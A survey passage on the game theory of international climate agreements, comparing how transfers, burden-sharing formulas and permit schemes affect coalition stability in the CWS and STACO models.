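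Finus and McGinty argue that models with only two types of country limit how unequal the stakes can be, and so miss the cases in which transfers work best. In such models, a single country can dominate only if it is the sole member of its type. The grand coalition holds at any size if two countries have 65% and 30% of the stakes and the remaining 5% is spread over the rest, but modeling this distribution requires three types. McGinty's 2007 paper let every country differ in both costs and benefits. Colmer reports that optimal transfers then made the agreement more than twice as effective as in models with identical countries or two types.

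Results also depend on how the countries' efforts combine. In the climate game, efforts add up. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) studies goods whose level depends on the smallest contribution, such as disease control, where a disease survives in whichever country controls it least. Identical countries need no agreement in this case, but countries that differ need one, and it fails without transfers. With transfers, even the grand coalition can be stable, particularly when a few countries want a much higher level than the rest. However, cooperation tends to gain little in the cases where the agreement is stable.

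In *Agreeing on public goods or bads*, Ansink and Weikard (2023) considered a good that some countries want more of and others want less of. Without an agreement, the two sides spend resources working against each other. The gain from avoiding this waste is large enough to make the grand coalition stable unless the countries are identical or nearly so. Inequality therefore helps for a different reason than in the climate game, where all countries want more abatement and differ only in how much.

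### Differences in costs

So far all countries have had the same abatement costs. Now let country i have its own cost slope cᵢ. The surplus becomes

σ(S) = ½ Σᵢ (1/cᵢ)[2Σⱼbⱼ² − (B − bᵢ)²],

where j runs over all members except i. This is a rearranged version of Finus and McGinty's general formula. Each term concerns the abatement done by one member, and it is positive if the stakes of the *other* members are concentrated enough.

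If all stakes are equal, every bracket has the same value, −(s − 1)(s − 3)b². Differences in costs change the size of the terms but not their sign, so side payments cannot hold together a coalition of more than three. Accordingly, Finus and McGinty find that the stable coalition has three members when countries differ only in costs. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge find only two, because the surplus of three members is exactly zero and they assume that countries cooperate only if they strictly gain.

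Costs do matter once stakes differ. In the four-country example, the large country's abatement contributes −1.5 to the surplus of 30, and each small country's contributes 10.5. The large country in effect buys abatement from the small ones, so the coalition is easier to hold when they can abate cheaply. Halving their cost slope would raise the surplus to 61.5. If their cost slope were instead more than 21 times the large country's, the surplus would be negative and the grand coalition would fail.

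Colmer compared the different kinds of inequality in a model with seven countries. He kept the average benefit and cost parameters at 100 while increasing the differences between countries. The table shows the best stable coalition at the widest spread, where the parameters run from 10 to 190 in steps of 30.

| What differs | Without transfers: members, gap closed | With optimal transfers: members, gap closed |
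|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 24% | 3, 24% |
| Costs only | 2, 2% | 3, 46% |
| Benefits only | 2, 12% | 4, 40% |
| Both; high benefits go with low costs | 2, 11% | 4, 58% |
| Both; high benefits go with high costs | 2, 2% | 4, 59% |

Every kind of inequality reduces what the coalition achieves without transfers and increases what it achieves with them. Differences in costs alone never enlarge the coalition, but they nearly double the share of the gap that it closes, because transfers can keep in the countries with the cheapest abatement. Without transfers those countries leave, since they would do most of the abatement for an ordinary share of the benefit.

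The seven-country results are also more modest than the four-country example. With benefits spread evenly from 10 to 190, the index for all seven countries is 0.19, far below the 0.45 that a coalition of seven needs. When only benefits differ, Colmer finds a stable coalition of four, but it only narrowly meets the condition, with an index of 0.413 against a threshold of 0.4. Its members have stakes of 10, 40, 100 and 190, so it includes the country with the most to gain and the two with the least. The countries with stakes of 70, 130 and 160 stay out.

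### Can inequality help without transfers?

Most economists in the field long believed that, without transfers, inequality could only make stable coalitions smaller. Finus and McGinty call this a "coalition folk theorem" because people repeated it without a proof. They show that it holds when countries differ in only one respect, or when countries with high benefits also have high costs. The exception in both cases is a coalition of three members that happen to be alike.

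Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge reported a small exception, in which one high-damage and one low-damage country could form a stable pair if the first country's damages were at most 41% higher than the second's. The journal version, Fuentes-Albero and Rubio (2010), kept this claim, but Glanemann (2012) proved it wrong in a comment on the paper. The expression for a member's gain from staying shows that neither member of the pair wants to leave, but that a second high-damage country would gain by joining. The low-damage country would then leave.

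A larger exception does exist. With unequal costs, member i stays without being paid if

bᵢ² Σⱼ(1/cⱼ) ≥ (B − bᵢ)²/2cᵢ.

The left side is what country i gains from the other members' extra abatement, and the right side is its net loss from abating on their behalf. A country with a small stake gains little, so it stays only if its own abatement is so expensive that it has to abate little. A country with a large stake can do more of the abatement. The right combination of high benefits with low costs, and low benefits with high costs, can therefore replace transfers. Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013) first found large stable coalitions of this kind, though theirs achieved little.

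Finus and McGinty constructed a stable grand coalition of ten countries that raises total welfare by 51%. Two of the countries receive 84% of the benefits, and abatement costs rise more than 1,100 times as steeply for the other eight. On these numbers, the two countries do 99.7% of the abatement and would close about 92% of the welfare gap by themselves. The example disproves the folk theorem, but the other eight participate largely in name.

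Finus and McGinty's claims about the size of the gains need similar care. In a three-country example, the welfare gap becomes about 17 times as wide when costs are very unequal, and 37 times as wide when benefits are also unequal and high benefits go with high costs. They hold the average cost slope constant, but two of the three countries end up with slopes 25 times flatter than before. Most of the abatement would take place in those two countries, so much of the extra gain comes from abatement becoming much cheaper overall. The journal version, Finus and McGinty (2019), changes "Diversity Pays!" in the subtitle to the more cautious "Diversity may pay!"

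Economists also disagree about which pattern real countries follow. Colmer argues that developing countries have the most to gain from abatement, because their economies depend heavily on farming, fishing and forestry, and that they can also abate cheaply. Finus and McGinty expect industrialised countries to care more about the climate but face high abatement costs, while developing countries can abate cheaply but give the problem lower priority. Colmer's pattern can help a coalition even without transfers, because the countries that benefit most also have low costs. Under Finus and McGinty's pattern, an agreement depends on industrialised countries paying developing ones to abate.

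The two views are partly about different things. Colmer looks at the physical harm a country can expect, whereas Finus and McGinty look at how much its government values preventing that harm. In the model, bᵢ is what country i would give up for one more unit of abatement, so a poor country that expects severe damage may still have a small stake.

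## The six-region CWS model: optimal transfers and outside money

China is in this position in the six-region CWS model. Warming of 2.5 °C would destroy a larger share of output in China than in the United States or Europe, but China discounts the future at twice their rate. A dollar of damage a century from now counts for 5 cents in China and 23 cents in the United States. China therefore has little reason to abate for its own sake, although it can abate more cheaply than any other region.

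### What each region pays and gains

Climate damage in CWS takes a share dᵢ(T/2.5)² of region i's output, where T is warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius. Cutting emissions by a fraction μ costs a share aᵢμ^2.887 of output, so costs rise steeply as cuts approach 100%. The table shows the values that Eyckmans and Finus used in the original version of the model, in *An Empirical Assessment of Measures to Enhance the Success of Global Climate Treaties* (2004). The last column shows how the gain from full cooperation would be split among the regions if none of them paid another.

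| Region | Output lost at 2.5 °C (dᵢ) | Output lost by ending all emissions (aᵢ) | Discount rate | Share of total gain, no transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.1% | 7% | 1.5% | 36% |
| Japan | 1.2% | 5% | 1.5% | 18% |
| European Union | 1.2% | 5% | 1.5% | 52% |
| China | 1.5% | 15% | 3% | −16% |
| Former Soviet Union | 0.9% | 15% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Rest of the world | 2.1% | 10% | 3% | −3% |

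For the same percentage cut in emissions, the last tonne costs about a sixth as much in China as in Japan, despite China's high 15% figure. In 1990 China emitted 18 times as much carbon per dollar of output as Japan, so the same percentage cut removes far more carbon per dollar of output.

The economists compute payoffs for every possible coalition, as in the standard test. Each region plans the whole period from the start, so none can respond later to what another has done. Without cooperation, the world cuts its emissions by an average of 4%. Full cooperation raises this to 37%, with cuts of 68% in China and 56% in the rest of the world. These two regions make most of the extra cuts and are worse off than they would be with no agreement.

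### What transfers achieve

Without transfers, only 10 of the 56 partial coalitions leave every member at least as well off as it would be with no agreement, and none of the 10 includes China. Eight of them are internally stable, but each of the eight has an outsider that would gain by joining, so no coalition is stable under open membership. If entry requires a unanimous vote, seven coalitions are stable. The best of these consists of the United States, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world, and it closes 61% of the welfare gap.

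Eyckmans and Finus then tried eight formulas for transfers. Each formula guarantees members what they would get with no agreement and divides the remaining gain by a fixed rule, such as equal shares or shares based on population or income per head. Under open membership, no formula stabilises a coalition of more than three regions. Equal shares do best, closing 68% of the gap with a stable coalition of China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world.

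Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus applied the almost ideal sharing scheme to the same model. Eyckmans and Tulkens (2005) report in *Optimal and Stable International Climate Agreements* that the scheme stabilises a coalition of the United States, the European Union, China and the rest of the world. This coalition closes 94.5% of the gap, and no other stable coalition closes more of it.

The formulas do worse because they start from the wrong payoff, the one each country would get with no agreement. Eyckmans and Tulkens give the example of a coalition of Japan, the European Union and the former Soviet Union, the closest match in CWS to the countries that ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Without transfers, the former Soviet Union would gain by leaving. A formula of this kind gives it enough to stay but takes so much from Japan that Japan would leave instead. The almost ideal scheme keeps all three in,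 but the gain is small because this coalition closes only 2.9% of the gap.

### Four regions or almost all countries?

Eyckmans and Finus later reported that the largest stable coalition in the 2006 study contained four of the six regions. The study concluded that transfers could bring almost all countries into a stable treaty. Both can be true because most countries belong to a single region, the rest of the world. The four-region coalition leaves out only Japan and the former Soviet states. In 1990, its members had 92% of the world's population and produced 77% of the emissions in the model.

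The two statements may also differ in which sources of money they include. Members can hold together a coalition of at most four regions by paying one another. Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus also considered money from outside the coalition, which could keep more regions in.

"Almost all countries" is still a generous description, because CWS treats the rest of the world as one region that makes a single decision to join or leave. In reality, Brazil, India and over a hundred other governments would each decide for themselves. Eyckmans and Finus acknowledge that this grouping may make stable cooperation look easier than it is. They also had to reduce the region's damage estimate in the cases where it acts alone, because the region would otherwise have abated an unrealistic amount without any agreement.

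### Who would supply outside money?

In the four-player game, covering the grand coalition's shortfall of 1 would raise the total payoff by 4⅓. There is less to gain in the original CWS, because the four-region coalition already closes 94.5% of the gap. Adding Japan would raise this to 96.6%, and adding the former Soviet Union instead would raise it to 99.1%. But *Climate Coalitions* (Bréchet, Gérard and Tulkens, 2007) reports that no five-region coalition in this version can cover its members' outside payoffs. Either enlargement would therefore need outside money.

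An obvious donor is an outsider that benefits from the coalition. If the former Soviet Union joined the other four, Japan would be the only region left outside, and it would enjoy the extra abatement for free. In general, an outsider j would pay up to

uⱼ(S) − uⱼ(S − i)

to stop member i from leaving coalition S. With positive externalities this amount is never negative, and several outsiders together may be willing to pay enough to cover the shortfall.

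A donor that is willing to promise a transfer may not be willing to pay it later. In the four-player game, the coalition BCD earns 8, but its members' outside payoffs add up to 9. If C and D receive their outside payoffs, B gets 5 and would get 6 by leaving. Player A gets 4⅓ while BCD holds and 1 if B leaves, so A would promise B the missing 1. But once B has joined and done its share of the work, A is better off keeping the money. B can foresee this and stays out. If A paid in advance, B could take the money and leave.

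With several donors, each would also prefer the others to pay. In practice, countries also fall into arrears, and by the early 2000s they had fallen far behind on payments due under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Convention on Biological Diversity.

A further difficulty for the grand coalition is that it has no outsiders, so its donor would have to be someone who is not a player, such as a private foundation. An international fund financed by the six regions would not help, because its money would come out of the payoffs it was supposed to top up.

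### A different test: core stability

Under Chander and Tulkens's rival test, core stability, the grand coalition needs no outside money. A country or group that leaves can still cooperate within the group, but all the remaining countries go back to acting alone. The grand coalition is stable if no group would earn more this way. If xᵢ is what country i receives in the grand coalition, then

Σ xᵢ ≥ V(S)

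must hold for every possible group S, where the sum runs over the members of S. For a single country, V(S) is simply its payoff with no agreement, which is usually much easier to match than its outside payoff.

Chander and Tulkens also proposed transfers that meet this condition. Each country receives its no-agreement payoff plus a share of the world's gain from full cooperation, equal to its share of the world's marginal damage (the harm done by a little more warming). They proved that these transfers work in simple models, but the proof does not cover CWS, so economists have to check every group of regions numerically. Eyckmans and Tulkens did so in 2003 and found that no group would gain by leaving.

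In *Efficiency vs. stability of climate coalitions*, Bréchet, Gérard and Tulkens (2010) repeated the exercise with CWS 1.2, a version of the model that uses newer data on population, productivity and emissions. The table shows how full cooperation changes each region's welfare compared with no agreement.

| Region | Without transfers | With Chander-Tulkens transfers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.46% | +0.25% |
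| Japan | +0.36% | +0.22% |
| European Union | +0.44% | +0.24% |
| China | −0.26% | +0.29% |
| Former Soviet Union | +0.45% | +0.22% |
| Rest of the world | −0.42% | +0.32% |

Without transfers, 18 groups would do better by leaving, including China alone and the rest of the world alone, but with transfers none would. The payments to China and the rest of the world amount to 59% of the total gain from cooperation. Some groups would still lose very little by leaving. For example, the five regions other than the former Soviet Union would lose only 0.012% of their joint welfare if they left together.

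Bréchet and colleagues also ran the standard test on the same version, and the grand coalition fails it whatever the transfers. Without transfers, only the pair of the United States and the European Union is both internally and externally stable. With transfers, 46 of the 57 coalitions of two or more regions are potentially internally stable.

The best of the 46 contains every region except the European Union. The original version's best coalition (the United States, the European Union, China and the rest of the world) can no longer hold together. Bréchet and colleagues explain that the European Union suffers large damages, so its membership commits the others to deep and costly emission cuts. No coalition of four or more regions passes if it includes the United States, the European Union and either China or the rest of the world. This fits the simpler models' result that two members with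 large stakes make a big coalition harder to hold together.

Bréchet and colleagues conclude that internal stability is only "a weakly desirable objective", since settling for a small coalition lowers welfare and leaves more carbon in the air. They recommend a treaty that includes all countries, with suitable transfers. But the grand coalition's higher welfare is no argument for the core test, because the two tests give different answers about whether countries would stay in that coalition. The welfare loss is also small in their own results, where the five-region coalition achieves close to the welfare of full cooperation.

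### What would the others do after a departure?

Both tests use the same model and payoffs, so they disagree only because they assume different responses from the remaining members when one leaves. Eyckmans and Finus accept that harsh punishment would make any agreement easier to enforce, but they argue that punishment must be credible, which rules out hurting the leaver no matter how much the remaining members hurt themselves. Finus's objection that real treaties fall short of full cooperation applies here too.

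The payoffs that Bréchet and colleagues published for CWS 1.2 show how much the remaining regions would lose by carrying out the threat to disband. If the former Soviet Union left the grand coalition, the other five regions would lose an amount equal to 93% of the world's gain from full cooperation by disbanding. If Japan left, the loss would be 88%. The loss would be smallest, at 24%, if the "rest of the world" region left, because the other five achieve little without it.

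Eyckmans and Tulkens, however, cite Chander's argument that the collapse could happen without anyone intending it as a punishment. Once one country has left, the remaining coalition is no longer the best possible one. If its members look far enough ahead, each has an incentive to leave too, and the agreement dissolves.

The results for CWS 1.2 give this argument some support, but not enough to justify expecting a complete collapse. After most single departures, transfers could not keep all five remaining regions in, so more departures are likely. But transfers can hold together every coalition of two or three regions and 10 of the 15 coalitions of four, so departures would probably stop well before every region acted alone. The threat is weakest against the European Union, because the other five regions form the one five-region coalition that transfers can stabilise.

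Some economists now model the chain of departures instead of assuming where it ends. *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* uses a different climate model and finds that countries able to predict the consequences of leaving can sustain much larger coalitions than the standard test allows. In *Simulating a Sequential Coalition Formation Process for the Climate Change Problem*, Finus, Rundshagen and Eyckmans take a similar approach with CWS, letting farsighted regions take turns making proposals and counterproposals. They stress that such a game is hard to set up and solve.

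### Why a later version holds all six regions

In CWS 2.0, one of the five models Lessmann and colleagues compared, the grand coalition is potentially internally stable, so it needs no outside money.

| | Original CWS (1.1) | CWS 1.2 | CWS 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent in the damage formula | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Discount rate, China and rest of the world | 3% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Discount rate, other regions | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
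| Potentially internally stable coalitions | 43 of 57 | 46 of 57 | 55 of 63 (total includes single regions) |
| Largest such coalition | 4 regions | 5 regions | 6 regions |

The change from four regions to five came from the new data on population, productivity and emissions, since the damage formula and discount rates stayed the same. The cause of the change from five to six is harder to identify. With an exponent of 3, warming of 5 °C does eight times as much damage as warming of 2.5 °C, compared with four times under the older formula. Steeper damages make cooperation more valuable, but they also make it more tempting to leave emission cuts to others.

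Bréchet and colleagues had already tried the higher exponent in CWS 1.2. It tripled the gain from cooperation, but the best coalition that transfers could support still had five regions. The surplus rose in 38 coalitions and fell in 19, and six coalitions lost potential internal stability. The exponent alone therefore does not explain the result in CWS 2.0. Bréchet and colleagues also report that changing the discount rate made little difference to stability, but they do not describe a test that changed the exponent and the discount rate together.

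The changes to the exponent and the discount rate are together still the most likely cause, because both raise the value of abatement to the rest-of-the-world region. In the two older versions, this region loses from full cooperation unless the others pay it. In CWS 2.0, according to Lessmann and colleagues, it prefers to stay in the grand coalition even without payment, so it can help to pay the others. But CWS 2.0 also has newer estimates of costs and damages, and no published experiment separates their effect from that of the exponent and the discount rate.

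The result also depends on treating the rest of the world as one player. In CWS 2.0, a single pair of regions is stable without transfers and closes 77% of the welfare gap, because one of the two is the rest of the world. The best coalition without that region closes only 21%. Splitting it into separate countries would test this, but the number of coalitions grows quickly with the number of players. Bréchet and colleagues were developing a version with 18 regions, which requires solving the model about 270,000 times.

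## The twelve-region STACO model: burden-sharing formulas against optimal transfers

Economists at Wageningen University began building STACO, short for Stability of Coalitions, with Finus in 2002. It divides the world into twelve regions, more than CWS does. India, Brazil, the energy exporters and a group of fast-growing Asian economies each decide for themselves whether to join or leave, and the "rest of the world" region produces only 6% of emissions. The twelve regions can form 4,083 different coalitions of two or more, and a computer tests every one.

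### Twelve regions with unequal stakes

In the first version, STACO-1, region i receives

γᵢbQ − (αᵢqᵢ³/3 + βᵢqᵢ²/2),

where qᵢ is its own abatement over a century, Q is world abatement, b is what one tonne of carbon kept out of the air is worth to the world, and γᵢ is the region's share of that benefit. The last tonne it abates costs αᵢqᵢ² + βᵢqᵢ. As in the simple algebraic model, outsiders do not change their own abatement when a coalition forms.

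The table gives each region's percentage share of the world total for the measures used below. The figures come from *An empirical test of new developments in coalition theory* (Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix, 2008). The last column weights regions by the inverse of income per head.

| Region | Benefits | Emissions, 2010 | GDP | Population | Inverse income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.6 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
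| Japan | 17.3 | 4.7 | 17.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| European Union (15 members) | 23.6 | 11.7 | 29.2 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| Other OECD | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Eastern Europe | 1.3 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Former Soviet Union | 6.8 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Energy exporters | 3.0 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| China | 6.2 | 19.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| India | 5.0 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 17.8 | 37.0 |
| Dynamic Asian economies | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
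| Brazil | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Rest of the world | 6.8 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 7.8 |

China can abate cheaply but gets 6% of the benefits. The European Union gets 24%, but for a cut of the same size, the last tonne it abates costs between 6 and 34 times as much as China's.

Suppose the European Union and China form a coalition without payments. In the original calibration b is $37.40, so acting alone the European Union abates until the last tonne costs $8.80, and China stops at $2.30. In the coalition, both abate until the last tonne costs $11.10. Marginal costs rise more slowly in China, so it adds much more abatement than the European Union before reaching that level. By a rough calculation from the published parameters, China would do about 97% of the extra abatement and receive 21% of the pair's benefit from it. China would be worse off than with no agreement, so it would leave.

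Without payments, only similar regions have much chance of staying together, and in STACO-1 even they fail under open membership. A coalition of all the industrialised regions would close 29% of the welfare gap, but Finus finds it unstable under every rule tried.

The contrast between China and Europe depends on disputed damage estimates. *STACO Technical Document 3* (Dellink, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) lists an alternative set of benefit shares for the first two versions of the model, with 6.4% for the European Union, hardly more than for China, 17% for India and 23% for the rest of the world. Finus and colleagues expect their general conclusions to hold under such changes, but they accept that the coalitions would then contain different regions. The overall value of abatement matters less. When they raised b from $37.40 to $77, world welfare under full cooperation tripled, but the stable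 coalitions hardly changed.

### Dividing the gains by formula

An outcome-based transfer rule divides the gains from cooperation. The formulas tried in CWS and STACO do this by adding a share of the gain to each member's no-agreement payoff. Finus compares six ways of setting the shares under open membership. Welfare over the century, in billions of dollars, is 1,960 without cooperation and 6,031 with full cooperation.

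| Gains shared by | Stable coalition | Global welfare | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | United States, Eastern Europe, energy exporters, China | 3,418 | 36% |
| GDP | European Union, China | 2,942 | 24% |
| Equal shares | Eastern Europe, China, India | 2,499 | 13% |
| Inverse income ("ability to pay") | China, India | 2,334 | 9% |
| Population | Energy exporters, China | 2,190 | 6% |
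| Inverse emissions | Brazil with Eastern Europe, or Brazil with China | 1,981 or 2,059 | 0.5% or 2.4% |

The two top-ranked formulas, which Finus calls pragmatic, favour regions that are already rich or pollute heavily. The other four are based on ideas of fairness, such as equal treatment of people or responsibility for past emissions, and they achieve much less.

*The Impact of Surplus Sharing on the Stability of International Climate Coalitions* (Weikard, Finus and Altamirano-Cabrera, 2004; journal version 2006) reports that stable coalitions tend to combine regions with low abatement costs, which are attractive partners for any region, with regions that have the largest claims under the sharing formula. China is in nearly every coalition in the table. Its partner is the European Union when claims are based on GDP, India when they are based on poverty, and the energy exporters when they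 are based on population.

### Why the fairness formulas do badly

Finus's explanation is that fairness formulas move too much money. Under a formula based on population or poverty, so much of the gain goes to developing regions that the industrialised regions leave the coalition.

The coalition stabilised by emission shares is a good example of this. The first column of figures below is a rough estimate, again calculated from the published parameters, of the share of the coalition's gain that each member needs to do as well inside as outside. The other columns show what each member would get under four of the formulas.

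| Member | Needs | Emissions | GDP | Equal | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37% | 37% | 74% | 25% | 9% |
| Eastern Europe | 8% | 8% | 3% | 25% | 4% |
| Energy exporters | 16% | 19% | 14% | 25% | 47% |
| China | 9% | 36% | 9% | 25% | 40% |

The United States needs by far the most, because it has a large stake and would still benefit from the others' abatement if it left. Population shares would give it a quarter of what it needs. GDP shares would give it twice what it needs and leave Eastern Europe and the energy exporters short. Emission shares would give all four regions enough, though with almost nothing to spare for the United States or Eastern Europe. This looks like luck, since a region's emissions don't measure what it could gain by leaving. Together the four regions need only about 70% of the gain, so optimal transfers could keep them all in with about 30%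 left over.

Coalitions of two need a different explanation. Any outcome-based formula would keep both members in, because if one leaves, no coalition remains and it gets only its no-agreement payoff, which the formula already guarantees. *Nash bargaining solutions for international climate agreements* (Yu, van Ierland and colleagues, 2017) confirms that every pair in a later version of STACO is internally stable for this reason. The same reasoning applies to the European Union and China, though Finus suggests that GDP shares hold them together because the payment is big enough for China and small enough for the European Union.

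The formulas differ in whether a third region wants to join the European Union and China. As an outsider, India gains from their abatement an amount equal to roughly 22% of what all three could gain together. Equal shares would give it 33%, so it joins, which also makes the European Union and China better off. But the European Union now needs about 37% to stay and gets only 33%, so it leaves. Eastern Europe can then join China and India, which produces the equal-shares coalition in Finus's results. Under GDP shares, India would get only 4%, so it stays out. The GDP formula performs well here partly because it makes membership unattractive to poor countries.

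### Dividing permits instead

Under an allocation-based rule, the coalition sets its members' total emissions and divides permits for that amount among them. A member that emits less than its allocation sells the spare permits to one that emits more, and these sales are the transfers. Because the rule does not set each member's gains directly, it does not guarantee that a member will do at least as well as it would without an agreement.

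The simplest allocation, grandfathering, gives out permits in proportion to base-year emissions. It works badly when countries' emissions grow at different rates. In a hypothetical coalition of two countries, each emitted 10 units in the base year. By the time the treaty applies, the first would emit 30 without cuts and the second still 10. The cheapest plan is for the first to cut to 20 and the second to 8, so the coalition issues 28 permits, 14 to each. The first country makes five-sixths of the cuts and must still buy six permits from the second. If permits were allocated in proportion to expected emissions instead, the first country would get 21 and could sell one.

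*Dynamic Transfer Schemes and Stability of International Climate Coalitions* (Nagashima, Dellink and van Ierland, 2006) found perverse payments of this kind in STACO. No coalition was stable under grandfathering. When permits were allocated according to emissions over the whole century, two small coalitions were stable: the European Union with China, and Japan with India.

An earlier STACO study had more favourable results for such permits. Finus reports that this 2006 study, by Altamirano-Cabrera and Finus, found stable coalitions when permits followed pragmatic rules, but none under any of the fairness rules. The results probably differ because STACO-1 holds emissions constant over the century, so a fast-growing country's emissions cannot outgrow its allocation.

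Results from STACO-1 also suggest that permits work better when the target is modest. Finus describes treaties in which every member must cut emissions by the same percentage from its no-agreement level and may trade the resulting permits. In one variant, each member proposes a percentage and the lowest proposal applies to all. A coalition of the United States, Japan, the European Union, China and India is then stable and closes 34% of the gap. If the median proposal applies instead, the United States, the European Union, China and India can form a stable coalition that closes 38%, slightly more than the best outcome-based formula. But other, weaker coalitions are also stable under the median rule, and on average the lowest proposal does better. It does better only because more regions are willing to accept a weak target, which yields less for any given coalition. With all twelve regions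 in, the lowest-proposal treaty would yield 3,345 billion dollars instead of 6,031 billion.

### What optimal transfers add

Nagashima, Dellink and colleagues (2009), in *Stability of international climate coalitions*, compared the main kinds of scheme in a single model, STACO-2, a new version of STACO in which each region can vary its abatement over time. The table combines their findings with details from the 2006 study and from Nagashima's doctoral thesis, *Game-theoretic analysis of international climate agreements* (2010), which includes the comparison.

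| Scheme | Stable coalitions |
|---|---|
| No transfers | European Union and Japan |
| Permits by initial emissions | None |
| Permits by emissions over the whole period | Small ones only; in the 2006 study, European Union and China, or Japan and India |
| Gains shared by emissions | Small ones only |
| Optimal transfers | Larger ones, some with both the United States and China, but never all twelve regions |

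Grandfathered permits thus do worse than no transfers, since they break up even the coalition of the European Union and Japan. Lessmann and colleagues likewise warn, based on this work, that transfers can damage an agreement if they ignore members' incentives.

The optimal rule in this comparison pays members in proportion to their outside payoffs, which are what they could get by leaving, so every member ends up the same percentage above its outside payoff. The rule belongs to the same class as the almost ideal sharing scheme, with each member's weight equal to its share of the total outside payoffs.

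Dellink and colleagues published a full set of payments under this rule for STACO-3, which covers greenhouse gases besides carbon dioxide and redraws some of the regions. Without transfers, the only stable coalition is Japan and Europe, and it closes 2.5% of the welfare gap. With optimal transfers, the best stable coalition has seven members and closes 68%. Payoffs are in billions of dollars, discounted to the present.

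| Member | No agreement | Transfer | Payoff in coalition | Outside payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,508 | −784 | 8,479 | 8,449 |
| Europe | 5,173 | −2,637 | 12,265 | 12,221 |
| Rest of Europe | 362 | +349 | 1,046 | 1,042 |
| China | 284 | +1,245 | 648 | 646 |
| India | 182 | +371 | 484 | 483 |
| Brazil | 245 | +364 | 714 | 711 |
| Rest of the world | 817 | +1,092 | 2,135 | 2,128 |

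Europe and the United States pay transfers to the other five members. Without its transfer China would get −597, so no coalition like this one can exist without payments. Japan stays outside, pays nothing and gains 8,845 compared with no agreement, more than any member does. It would lose 677 by joining.

Each member gets only 0.36% more than its outside payoff, and the coalition's total surplus is $92 billion out of a joint payoff of $25,772 billion. If outside payoffs are even half a percent higher than the model estimates, the coalition cannot hold. Estimates of climate damage a century ahead are far less accurate than that, so we can have little confidence in the coalition's predicted membership.

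No transfers among members could keep all twelve regions in the coalition. In the grand coalition, Japan and Europe have 3,212 billion dollars more than they need to stay, but the other ten regions are 11,480 billion short. That leaves a shortfall of about 8,270 billion, a fifth of what the world gains from full cooperation.

Yu and colleagues also used STACO-3 and reached a less hopeful result. They first divided the gains by formula, using weights that represent different sources of bargaining power. With equal weights, the best stable coalition closed 9% of the gap. The figure was about 8% with weights based on patience, abatement or abatement costs, and 2% with weights that favour regions with little climate damage. GDP weights did best, at 23%, with a coalition of the United States, high-income Asia, China and Brazil. When members instead received their outside payoffs first, the best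 stable coalition was Europe, China, India and the model's "rest of the world" region, which closed 36%. More than 190 coalitions were stable under this rule, but none had more than six members.

Both studies report identical payoffs for no cooperation and for full cooperation. Yet Dellink and colleagues find a stable coalition of seven regions that closes 68% of the gap between them, while Yu and colleagues find none that closes more than 36%. Neither study explains the difference, but the timing of payments may be the cause. Yu and colleagues divide the gains period by period, and regions discount the future at very different rates, about 4% a year in Europe and 11% in China. A payment due decades from now therefore costs Europe more, in present value, than it is worth to China. The payments that Dellink and colleagues list balance exactly in present value, as they would if members paid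 everything at the start. If this explains the difference, the larger coalition depends on rich regions paying for a century of abatement in advance.

Optimal transfers still beat every formula that Yu and colleagues tried, and Nagashima found that they did much better than the simpler schemes in STACO-2. Nagashima adds that optimal transfers would also be harder to negotiate, because they require detailed knowledge of what each region would gain by leaving. A government has an incentive to exaggerate that gain, whereas population and GDP are public. Weikard and Dellink point out that the optimal transfer rule also stops being optimal once members can renegotiate.

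### Entry rules and parallel coalitions

Restricting entry helps most when there are no transfers. Without transfers, STACO-1 has one stable coalition if a majority of members must approve a newcomer and three if all must. The gains are small. The coalition that is stable under majority voting, which consists of the former Soviet Union, Brazil and the rest of the world, closes 4% of the gap. When members share gains by a formula and only one coalition can form, a vote on entry adds little.

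It matters much more if several coalitions can exist side by side. A region that rejects the main agreement can then join another with partners more like itself. In Finus's results, the best arrangement without transfers but with a unanimous vote on entry has three coalitions: other OECD countries with India and Brazil, the former Soviet Union with the rest of the world, and the energy exporters with China. Together they close 12% of the gap, twice as much as the best single coalition under the same voting rule.

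Finus and colleagues added transfers, using the higher value of abatement. With gains shared according to GDP, a single coalition of the European Union and China closes 24% of the gap. Adding three more coalitions (the United States with the dynamic Asian economies and Brazil, Japan with Eastern Europe, and the other OECD countries with the energy exporters) raises this to 33%. Majority voting is enough to keep the four coalitions stable. Under open membership, they and every other set of parallel coalitions they tested are unstable, because members can switch coalitions as well as leave to act alone.

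These results all rely on burden-sharing formulas. Finus and colleagues note that nobody had yet worked out optimal transfers for several coalitions at once, where a member could leave one coalition to join another.

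## Five climate models compared: how large stable coalitions become

With optimal transfers, all six regions in CWS 2.0 can form a stable coalition, while the best stable coalition in STACO-3 has seven of the twelve regions. The two models differ in their regions, costs and damages, so neither result is strong evidence of what transfers can achieve in general. To find out which results depend on the model, Lessmann and colleagues applied the same stability tests to these two models and to MICA, WITCH and RICE.

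### The five models

RICE, the oldest of the five, dates from 1996, and CWS is a modified version of it. MICA has a similar structure but adds international trade in goods. WITCH is the most detailed, with separate investment choices for energy technologies such as coal plants and wind turbines. STACO is the simplest, because it takes economic growth as given and only compares the benefits and costs of abatement.

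| | MICA | STACO-3 | CWS 2.0 | WITCH | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | 11 | 12 | 6 | 13 | 6 |
| Rate of time preference | 3% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3%, falling to 2% | 3% |
| Average interest rate | 5.26% | 4.17% | 1.50% | 5.35% | 4.98% |
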